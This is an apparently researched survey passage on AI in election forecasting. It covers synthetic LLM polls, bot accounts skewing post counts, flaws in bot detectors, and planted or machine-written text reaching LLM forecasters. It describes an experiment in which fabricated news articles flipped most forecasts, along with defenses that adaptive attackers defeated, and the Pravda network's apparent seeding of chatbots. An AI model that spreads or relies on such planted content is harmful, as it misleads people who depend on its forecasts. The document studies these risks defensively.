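A fair test requires an election held after the model's training text ends. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared the two methods in 14 races. Synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the Democratic and Republican candidates, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. This measure gives large misses extra weight, and an error in the margin is about twice the error in each candidate's share.

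Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. A difference of 1.9 points over 14 races is also not large. Polls also did poorly that year. Stevenson compared the final polls of five organizations in up to six close Senate races and found that their average error in the margin ranged from 2.1 points, for *The New York Times* and Siena, to 7.15, for Emerson. The gap between the most and least accurate of these pollsters was wider than the gap Verasight found between polls and simulations.

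### A company that simulates elections

Companies have sold simulated electorates since at least 2024. The best documented seller is Aaru, an American startup. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) reports that Aaru used census and other data to create at least a thousand simulated voters in every key state, each with hundreds of traits. It gave them news that such people might read, up to two days before the vote, and then asked who they would vote for.

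Chua published the results the day before the election, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. Aaru gave Trump a 73.3% chance of winning Arizona, 62.1% in North Carolina and 61.8% in Georgia. It gave Harris 63.3% in Michigan, 53.4% in Nevada, 52.4% in Pennsylvania and 50.9% in Wisconsin. Trump won all seven, so Aaru favored the wrong candidate in four. Its forecasts have a Brier score of 0.226, slightly better than always answering 50%. Because the states all swung the same way, they are closer to one test than to seven, and the score is weak evidence of how well the method works.

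One of Aaru's founders told Semafor, in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), that the forecast was "within the margin of error" and that the company had done well. Silver Bulletin objected that the term has no meaning for a sample of AI agents. Aaru could make the margin as small as it liked by creating more agents, but, as with Meng's large samples, this would not reduce a bias that the agents share.

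Aaru's forecast was also close to those that relied on polls. On 2 November it gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the presidency, against 48.2% in Silver Bulletin's model. The simulated voters read the news, which is full of polls in the last week of a campaign, so the two forecasts may have shared much of their information.

Aaru has reported better results since. According to Fortune (2026), its simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Two months before the Fortune article, Silver Bulletin wrote that if Aaru had examples of its method outperforming polls, it had not shared them. Silver Bulletin did not count two examples from a report by Aaru and the consulting firm EY because neither was a prediction made in advance.

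Ben Warner, a co-founder of the rival firm Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that the method may work even though academics have failed with it, because companies invest far more in it. His firm averages predictions from several models and prompts, and showed the newsletter a comparison in which its predictions matched survey results more closely than those of a recent academic method. His objection is fair for studies that use one model and one prompt. But Warner also said that asking people how they will vote would probably be more accurate than using other data.

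Nate Silver raised a problem that better engineering may not solve. A model can estimate what young Black Trump voters think from what similar people thought before, but if their opinion shifts, someone has to reach them to find out. Simulated voters could reflect the shift only if other people had already written about it.

### Where the skew comes from

Unrepresentative training text may explain the errors on Harris, but other causes are possible. The developer's further training or the wording of the prompt could bias the answer, or the training text could end before she entered the race. Parikh and colleagues propose several explanations along these lines but do not test them.

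Experiments show that changing the training text can change a model's estimates of opinion. *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) further trained existing models, such as Google's BERT, on particular news sources. The models' answers to survey questions then resembled those of people who used the same sources, even after the researchers accounted for demographic differences. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on politically biased text can deepen a model's bias, according to *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024). Neither experiment measures how much of a current model's error comes from skewed training text.

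Later training can also shift a model's politics. In a comparison of 24 models cited by the Czech study, most conversational models gave left-of-center answers, but further training could move them to any part of the political spectrum. The study also cites earlier work showing that models trained on human ratings of their answers most resemble liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Refusals to answer questions about Harris are a clear sign of later training, since training a model only to continue text does not teach it to decline such questions. A pollster quoted by Silver Bulletin said that in early experiments, simulated respondents would not give answers as racist, sexist or negative as real people's. If later training suppresses negative answers in general, it could raise favorability estimates for any politician, which would fit Harris's figures and some of Trump's.

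Most research on political lean tests models' own positions, which is limited evidence of how well they estimate public opinion. *Large Means Left* (2025) had models judge statements from a German voting guide and found that left-leaning bias grows with a model's size. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) asked models to vote and found that they favored the left in both American and European elections. Neither study asked models what voters think. A model's own lean could bias its estimates of the public, but then its estimates of Trump's favorability should have been too low compared with every poll, and they were too high compared with three of the five.

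The wording of prompts is a poor explanation for the errors on Harris, because the same neutral question was used for both candidates. Wording can change answers, though. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contested issues in pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones.

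The timing of the training text fits the contrast between the candidates better. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, nine months before Harris became the Democratic candidate. Trump had been at the center of national politics for almost a decade, and the models' estimates for him differed by only about 10 points. With less text about how voters saw Harris as a candidate, the models may have guessed. But web access should then have made up for the missing text, and it did not. The models may not have searched for polls, or may have given them too little weight.

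Data that Cen and colleagues have already collected could help to show whether models overstated Harris's favorability because they lean towards Democrats or because she entered the race late. They asked the same question about Joe Biden, who, like Trump, had been in the news for years. A lean towards Democrats would be the likelier cause if models overstated his favorability as much as hers, and her late entry would be likelier if they did not. To separate the effects of the training text from those of the developer's later training, researchers could ask one model the question before and after that later training. None of the studies described here did this for estimates of what voters think.

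A forecaster can correct a stable error without knowing its cause. Parikh and colleagues recommend adjusting models' estimates with past polls, checking the correction separately for each candidate, and combining models with polls instead of replacing polls with models. There is some evidence that combining them helps. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained models on volunteers' choices between policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of the volunteers gave a better estimate of all the volunteers' preferences than the sample alone. This does not show that a model can correct for the absence of people who never took part.

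## Bots and coordinated accounts in election data

Weighting a sample by age or region assumes that each account belongs to one person with one vote. But software runs some accounts, and some people run many. Volunteers may also coordinate to post the same messages. A program that counts posts will include all of this activity.

### How fake accounts change a forecast

Suppose real people write 800 posts about an election, 400 for each of two candidates, and bots write another 200, of which 150 favor candidate A and 50 favor candidate B. A then has 550 posts out of 1,000, and a tie becomes a lead of 55% to 45%. In general,

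error in A's share = b × (s − h)

where b is the bots' share of all posts, s is A's share of the bots' posts and h is A's share of the posts by real people. In the example, 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5) gives an error of 5 points. Bots that split the same way as people do no harm to the forecast, however many there are. If bots write only 2% of the posts, they can't move a tied count by more than a point.

The error is harder to remove once real users repeat what the bots post. Suppose they repeat half of the bots' posts, once each, in the same proportions. A's share rises to 56.8%. Deleting every bot's posts still leaves A at 52.8%, because the repeated posts come from real users.

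### Nine accounts in Massachusetts

Metaxas and Mustafaraj documented an early case of coordinated accounts, in the Massachusetts Senate race between Martha Coakley and Scott Brown, in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* (2010) and again in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (2017). They were already collecting every tweet that named either candidate. On 15 January 2010, four days before the vote, someone created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes, with names such as "CoakleyCatholic". Over 138 minutes the accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 people. The tweets linked to a website, registered the same day, that used recordings out of context to claim falsely that Coakley opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms.

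The nine accounts were new and had no followers, so they addressed their tweets to particular people. Almost all of the recipients (96%) had tweeted about the race in the previous few hours. A quarter of them, 143 people, retweeted the message to an estimated 61,732 followers. A later news report, Lever's *'Twitter bombs' may deliver late election surprise* (2012), put the number of retweets at 60,000, which seems to be the size of the possible audience. Twitter soon suspended the accounts.

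The attack on Coakley would have raised her share in a count of mentions. The volume method gave her 53.9%, which was 6.3 points too high. If its count included the 929 tweets and one retweet from each of the 143 people, removing them lowers her share to 53.3%, so the attack explains only about 0.6 points of the error.

Larger efforts could distort tweet counts more in a race of this size. Lever also reports that a team led by Filippo Menczer of Indiana University traced 20,000 tweets supporting Republican congressional candidates in 2010 to two accounts. Adding 20,000 tweets to Brown's count in Massachusetts would have raised his share of tweets from 46.1% to 55.4%.

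### The 2016 presidential campaign

The best-known estimate of bots in an election comes from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016). Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016, and looked for bots with a program now called Botometer. Botometer is trained on accounts that people have labeled as human or bot. It gives each account a score between 0 and 1 based on over a thousand features, such as how often the account posts and whether its profile is customized. Bessi and Ferrara counted accounts that scored above 0.5 as bots.

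The researchers estimated that about 400,000 accounts, nearly 15% of the total, were bots and had written 3.8 million tweets, or 19%. Because Twitter limited the number of requests, they ran Botometer on only the 50,000 most active accounts, found 7,183 likely bots, and applied the same proportion to everyone else. But the most active 2% of accounts are not a random sample, and constant posting is one of the signs that Botometer looks for. The 7,183 accounts wrote 2.3 million tweets, so if Botometer classified them correctly, bots wrote at least 11% of the total. The 19% estimate depends on bots being as common among occasional users as among the busiest.

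Bessi and Ferrara's figures suggest that bots had little effect on the balance between Trump and Clinton supporters in their data. Using hashtags, they identified 17,202 Trump supporters, including 1,867 bots, and 7,112 Clinton supporters, including 590 bots. Trump's share of these accounts is 70.7% with the bots and 70.2% without them. The difference is small because the bots favored Trump by about three to one and the human accounts leaned almost as far. Trump won 49% of the two-candidate vote, about 22 points below his share of the accounts, and about 21 points of that gap remain when only the accounts that Botometer rated human are counted.

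Counting posts instead of accounts could give bots more weight. The technology site Motherboard reported a separate Oxford University estimate that bots wrote a third of pro-Trump tweets and a fifth of pro-Clinton tweets between the first two debates. Removing those tweets would multiply the ratio of pro-Trump to pro-Clinton tweets by (2/3) / (4/5), or about 0.83, which would lower a 50% Trump share to about 45%. This correction may also remove some real people's tweets, because Oxford researchers have treated 50 tweets a day as a sign of automation, and some very keen people post that often.

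Ordinary users can also skew a count by repeating a few messages. Darwish, Magdy and Zanouda (2017), in *Trump vs. Hillary*, collected the 50 most retweeted election tweets of each day from 1 September to election day. These 3,450 tweets and their retweets made up over 40% of all election tweets. Trump's own account wrote 700 of them, which drew 8.7 million retweets, and Clinton's wrote 698, which drew 4.7 million. Anyone trying to change the count would therefore gain most by getting a message into this small group of widely shared tweets.

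### The 2018 midterms and the analyst's choices

*Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (Deb et al., 2019) tested whether removing bots changes a result. It compared each state's share of tweets containing "#ivoted" on election day in 2018 with its share of the votes cast. A state with a much larger share of the tweets than of the votes might be one where people had trouble voting.

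Botometer classified about 21% of the users as bots. With those users removed, 47 states fitted the pattern. The exceptions were New York, whose share of tweets was 5.8 standard deviations too high, and California and Texas, whose shares were each 2.2 too high. Including the bots left the results essentially unchanged. This follows from the formula for two candidates, in which bots distort a comparison between states only if they are more common in some states than in others. Bots were slightly less common than average in all three exceptions.

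Removing retweets changed the results more. Texas fell from 2.2 standard deviations to 0.4, so it no longer looked unusual, while New York rose to 6.3. Either choice was defensible, but a researcher's list of suspicious states would have depended on which one they made. Deb and Badaway compared this to a "garden of forking paths", in which reasonable decisions about cleaning data lead to different conclusions. They found no evidence of widespread fraud or voter suppression in the three states, and suggested that popular local candidates might explain some of the extra tweets.

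Researchers also have to choose the score above which they call an account a bot. Deb and Badaway used 0.3 instead of 0.5 because a new version of Botometer had changed the scale. The rise from 15% bots in 2016 to 21% in 2018 is therefore poor evidence that bots had become more common.

### How often a bot detector is wrong

Even an accurate detector flags many people as bots when bots are rare. When Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company said that bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023, *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*). Suppose the true figure is 5%, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of people. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 450 of the 500 bots and 950 of the 9,500 people. Of the 1,400 flagged accounts, 68% belong to people. Counting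 every flagged account as a bot would put the share of bots at 14%, almost three times the true figure.

A researcher who knew the detector's error rates could correct the estimate:

true share of bots = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

When a detector flags 14% of accounts, catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of human accounts, the estimated share of bots is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. This estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 12% of human accounts, the same 14% would imply that fewer than 3% of accounts were bots.

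Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured Botometer's errors on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy to classify because they belonged to politicians or self-declared bots. The rest came from a collection labeled by Botometer's developers. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser weighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots and used a strict threshold of 0.76, taken from a study of the 2017 German election. Of the accounts above it, 41% were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. A researcher using it would have estimated about 5% bots instead of 15%, the opposite error from the one in the example above. Scores also changed enough over three months that 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the threshold at least once, so a researcher's results could depend on the day the scores were collected.

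Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked flagged accounts by hand. The German study had found that 9.9% of the parties' Twitter followers were bots during the campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. They also checked 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. Of these, 116 belonged to people or organizations and showed no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless automated accounts.

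Critics also object to the choice of threshold for counting an account as a bot. A researcher who expects many bots tends to set the threshold low and find many, so the estimate partly reflects that expectation.

Their evidence of false alarms is strong, but it doesn't show that political bots are absent. They did not check accounts that Botometer rated human, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer misses most bots at a strict threshold. They also could not inspect accounts that Twitter had removed. In the 2018 midterm data, Botometer gave no score for 42,904 accounts, and Twitter had suspended 99% of them.

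### Training labels and the defenders' replies

Hays and colleagues traced many of these errors to the labeled accounts used to train detectors. On one widely used collection, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". It worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so a detector that learns this rule will fail on other data.

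Hays and colleagues trained bot detectors on nine of ten collections of accounts and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each in turn. For six of the ten, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on bots and on people) was between 52% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors did better mainly on collections that shared accounts or methods with the training data. Labels can also be politically biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

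Botometer's developers replied to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts to some degree. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found one possible case of automation, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. They agreed that a newer version of Botometer performed better and answered some of their criticism.

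In *Social Bots* (2023), the developers acknowledge that detectors still struggle with unfamiliar accounts. They recommend labeling a batch of accounts from the discussion under study and training a new detector on them. Where that is impractical, they advise looking at the whole distribution of scores instead of choosing an arbitrary threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already rejected the second suggestion, because groups with the same proportion of bots can have quite different score distributions. Pew Research Center chose its threshold more carefully in its own study of bots, classifying a subset of accounts by hand and using the threshold that came closest to those judgments.

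The dispute was still going on in September 2025, when *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025) attributed the field's problems to hyped results and widespread bias. The critics are right about estimates that nobody has checked by hand. In the Massachusetts case, however, the researchers identified the nine accounts without a detector, using their names, creation times and nearly identical messages.

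For a forecast, whether a detector wrongly flags both sides at the same rate matters more than how many people it wrongly flags. In the example of 800 human posts and 200 bot posts, a detector that removes 90% of the bot posts and 10% of each side's human posts leaves A with 50.7% of the remaining posts, close to the true tie. If it instead removes 20% of the posts by A's supporters, perhaps because they post more often, and 5% of those by B's, A's share falls to 46.5%, and the error now favors B instead of A.

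### Effects on voters

Bots can distort a forecast based on post counts without changing any votes, because their own posts are counted. They could also persuade voters, but this need not distort the forecast if those voters' posts reflect their new choice. Researchers have much better evidence that bots post about elections than that they persuade anyone.

Metaxas told Lever that he could not tell whether the attack on Coakley "made a measurable difference in the election", though he thought such an attack could matter in a very close race. Bessi and Ferrara found that people retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other people. The bots' messages therefore spread, but this doesn't show that they changed minds, because people often retweet what they already believe. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) reports that bots made activists' posts more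 negative but did not reduce their activity. Such an effect would enter a sentiment-based forecast through real people's posts, but it doesn't show that votes changed. Whether online campaigns change votes is a question with serious consequences. In 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote after reports of a coordinated online campaign.

### Accounts run by language models

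Most of this evidence comes from a time when bots mainly repeated themselves. The nine Massachusetts accounts were easy to spot because they sent much the same message several times a minute. In 2016, people replied to bots about a tenth as often as to each other, and Bessi and Ferrara suggested that the bots were too crude to hold a discussion. An LLM can now keep up a conversation and write a different post for each recipient at little cost.

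In 2023, Menczer and Kai-Cheng Yang described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. They found the network because some accounts had mistakenly posted the chatbot's refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". This method catches only careless operators, so it cannot show how common such accounts are. Software for recognizing machine-written text could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones. The datasets that Hays and colleagues examined all date from 2020 or earlier, so detectors trained on them had no examples of this kind of account. Gallwitz and Kreil's search, which found no malicious bots, also predates ChatGPT.

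Researchers have lost much of the data they need to detect bots and coordinated accounts. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Botometer, a bot-detection tool, now relies on an archive of data from before June of that year. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

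Botometer scores still appear in new research. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used them to classify accounts that had endorsed false claims about cancer. A third of the 96,836 accounts had no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. The study repeated its analysis at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, which is a good way to test whether the choice of threshold affects the results, but if the scores themselves are wrong, the results will be wrong at every threshold.

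An election forecaster who counts posts today is therefore less able to estimate b, the bots' share, than Bessi and Ferrara were in 2016, and bots have become cheaper to run and harder to recognize. Fake accounts can also mislead a forecaster who never counts posts, because they can spread planted news articles that a language model may later treat as fact.

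## Planted and machine-written text in what language models read

Planted text can reach an LLM forecaster through its training data or through a search on the day of the forecast. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the damage is harder to repair when it comes through training. A developer can block a website from search results at any time, but removing what a model has learned requires expensive retraining. For elections, the search route is more urgent because training text usually ends months before the vote, so a false story about the last week of a campaign can reach the forecast only through search.

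### Fabricated news in a forecaster's search results

Lu and Zhang tested the search route with the questions and news archive they used to measure how reading affects forecasts. Their three forecasters were built on small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Each forecaster searched the archive, rated every article it found for relevance from 1 to 6, summarized the highest-rated ones, and took the median of five forecasts.

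The researchers then had a language model write news articles supporting a chosen answer, and added them to their own copy of the archive without publishing anything on the web. They assumed an attacker who can publish articles but cannot see or change the forecaster. They considered only forecasts that started on the other side of 50% from the attacker's answer, and counted a forecast as flipped if it crossed to the attacker's side.

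Articles arguing for yes flipped 56% of these forecasts by the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B when there was one article per question, 70% with three, 74% with five and 89% with ten. Five such articles per question flipped 74% to 77% of forecasts across the three forecasters. One of the three ran on a model from a different company than the model that wrote the articles, so an attacker would not need to know which model a forecaster runs on.

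Some forecasts would have flipped without the fabricated content. When the researchers reran the Qwen forecaster unchanged, 12% of forecasts crossed the 50% line by chance. When they added five balanced articles, 30% of the forecasts below 50% rose above it. The fabricated content therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points.

The balanced articles had this effect because of the upward drift that had already worsened the forecaster's score before any planting. Its average forecast was 20% with no articles and 46% with three to five. Fabricated articles arguing for yes worsened the score from 0.250 to 0.451, but those arguing for no improved it to 0.217, because most of the questions ended in no and the forecasts were already too high. A good score therefore doesn't rule out manipulation.

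The same five fabricated articles moved forecasts by 21 to 22 points whether the researchers labeled them as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the archive. The relevance filter favored the fabricated articles because their author had written them to fit the question. It gave them an average of 5.8 out of 6, against 3.4 for genuine articles. Forecasts from the version of Qwen2.5-7B with the base-rate prompt and the tighter filter moved even further than those from the standard version, because the filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the fabricated ones.

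The prompt allowed large moves away from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. That is a sensible rule for handling sincere exaggeration, but a fabricated article can present made-up events as confirmed.

One question was whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency, would be insolvent in 2025. The market price implied a 9% chance, and the forecaster estimated 15%. After reading five fabricated articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings, it estimated 95%. The question resolved as no. The forecaster's odds had risen from 3:17 to 19:1, so it treated the articles as about 108 times as likely to appear if Tether was failing as if it was not.

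That ratio makes sense only if false reports are very rare. Suppose a search would find such articles in 90% of cases where a company was failing and, because anyone can publish, in 10% of cases where it was not. The ratio is then 9, and the estimate should rise from 15% to about 61%. It should rise less if no other outlet carries the story, since the failure of a large company would be widely reported. Five articles by the same author should count as one piece of evidence.

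### Defenses

Lu and Zhang tried three defenses, and each failed against an attacker who adapted to it. Accepting only articles from a list of established publishers blocked fabricated articles from unknown websites without making ordinary forecasts worse, but the system has to verify that each article really came from the publisher it names. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median reduced the effect of one fabricated article to the level of chance, but five fabricated articles still flipped 52% of forecasts. A filter for text that looks machine-written removed every fabricated article at first, but it became much less effective when the researchers changed how the articles were written.

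They recommend combining several checks, such as confirming a report through independent sources and comparing the forecast with a market price. Averaging the forecast with the market price could also limit the damage. Kim and colleagues gave the model's own forecast a weight of 30% for earnings calls, which would reduce a shift of 21.5 points to about 6.5. This protection would fail if traders believed the same articles.

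The experiment probably overstates what an attacker could achieve with the same number of articles on the real web, where a search service must first find and index them. Fabricated articles flipped 74% of forecasts on Polymarket questions and 58% on Metaculus questions, which have longer horizons and more detailed resolution criteria. The Metaculus figure is based on only 57 questions, however.

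### The Pravda network and chatbots

The best-known case of suspected planting on the real web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They concluded that the network was aiming at chatbots instead of human readers.

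According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of their answers and were noncommittal in 18.2%. Riddle, a website about Russian politics, reports that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 94 of those did not link directly to a Pravda site.

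The chatbots may have picked up some of these claims elsewhere, because the Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The audit shows that chatbots repeated false claims that Pravda had spread, but it doesn't show that Pravda caused them to do so.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation: data voids, or topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. They argued that the network's sites should turn up for many kinds of question if it had successfully influenced chatbots in general, but mainly for obscure ones if data voids were responsible.

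On 22 April 2025 the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major outlets had debunked, and five closely matched very specific Pravda stories. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited Pravda sites. The prompts matching Pravda stories produced 20 of the answers that cited Pravda sites, NewsGuard's prompts produced 14, and the well-known claims produced none.

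Alyukov and colleagues also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Wording may explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Euromaidan Press reported in *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) that six of ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test repeated a false claim when asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. That question assumes the ban happened. The academic version of the question, listed in the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), asked whether he had banned it, and no answer cited a Pravda site.

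The chatbots may also have improved, or publicity around NewsGuard's report may have prompted fact-checks that filled the void. In an informal test that the University of Technology Sydney published in November (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social claim and linked to fact-checkers.

The academic study is good evidence that Pravda sites rarely appear in answers to ordinary questions. It is weaker evidence that planting does not work, because planted text would also be most visible in data voids, where little else exists on a subject. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that data voids and deliberate seeding both play a part. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out a campaign that targets data voids, but thought it unlikely here because the network republishes material on every subject, whether or not other outlets cover it.

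For a forecaster, what a search returns matters more than the Pravda network's motive. The network gets some of its visibility from links on other websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, found in *Link by link* that many ordinary sites link to Pravda pages. Search engines treat those links as signs of trust, even when the linking page refutes the story.

A 2026 study by the British think tank Demos points to the same weakness. Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation posing as a human rights group, and asked models from five companies about them in English, German and French (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, according to Carl Miller's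 *AI Manipulation*. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without saying that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues, who counted only answers that confirmed a false claim. Demos also tested some small or old models. OpenAI replied that its model in the test was now retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

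### Planted text in training data

All these tests mix what a model learned in training with what it found by searching. DFRLab examined training data separately by checking Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. One monthly release contains about 2 billion pages, so the Pravda pages are a tiny share, though they could be a larger share of the text on a narrow topic.

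DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had absorbed such text by giving it the openings of known articles and checking whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive contained nearly 10,000 pages from one of that operation's sites. A model therefore does not necessarily learn a text that is in the archive, perhaps because developers filter and deduplicate their data.

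DFRLab could not run a proper test on Pravda itself, because the model's training text ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared. The lab predicts that the material will almost certainly skew future models' answers, but its tests do not show this. Even a model that can continue the RT story may call it false when asked. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers took the precaution of removing the Pravda network and other sanctioned websites from its training text.

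### How much of the web machines now write

Most machine-written text has no political purpose, but it now makes up a large part of what models read. Estimates of its share vary with what researchers count.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of newly published English pages from the Internet Archive.

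| Study | What it counted | Share written or edited by AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24 |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | More than 33 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35 |

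Part of the variation comes from the age of the pages, since a sample of the whole web includes many written before ChatGPT existed. Pew Research Center's figure for newer pages covers only those with a publication date in their code. Pew estimates that 10% to 15% of pages have one and does not consider them a random subset.

Age cannot explain the gap between 33% and 10% for English pages in the summer of 2026. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that a detector called Open Pangram flagged. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector along with a second one for English, corrected for missed machine text and false alarms, and left out very short pages. These choices probably explain most of the gap, but neither study measures how much each contributes. Both found a steady rise, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that the rise has sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points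 a year since January 2025.

A forecaster that searches the web will find less machine-written text if it reads official and well-known websites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contain machine-written text, compared with 5.8% on .gov addresses. The share is 27.5% on the websites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on those with the most.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and found that about 16% of the cited sources they could read were machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These are probably underestimates, since the detector they used missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text.

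Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in accuracy as the share of machine-written text grew, but AI-written pages were more alike than human-written ones and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. If social media posts have changed in the same way as websites, the more positive text would raise a candidate's score under the sentiment method. And if ten websites use AI to rewrite a single report of a poll, a forecaster may see ten articles that seem to confirm one another. Lu and Zhang's forecasters raised their probabilities as they read more, so such copies could move a forecast without anyone intending it.

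### Stronger models and real elections

Lu and Zhang tested only small models and acknowledge that larger ones may be harder to mislead. They also cite a study in which researchers gave advanced research agents a link to a fake news site in five scenarios, and the agents appear to have been misled. That study did not score probabilities, and five cases are too few to show how often this happens.

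Larger models seem better at judging whether a text endorses a claim or only discusses it. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders marked which of 2,183 search results supported Russian propaganda narratives. The best LLM scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed propaganda and false alarms. Smaller models often mistook a page on the topic for one that endorsed the narrative, much as Lu and Zhang's filter mistook relevance for reliability. Even the best model made many errors, and a blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages because mainstream sites carried the same claims.

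Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results the same but varying the stored notes about the user. When a note said that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. So these models, unlike Lu and Zhang's forecasters, respond to publishers' names. But a note saying that the user distrusted mainstream media made them cite sources of misinformation or conspiracy theories more often, by 6.3 points. Hagar measured citations, so the experiment does not show whether the notes would change the probabilities the models give.

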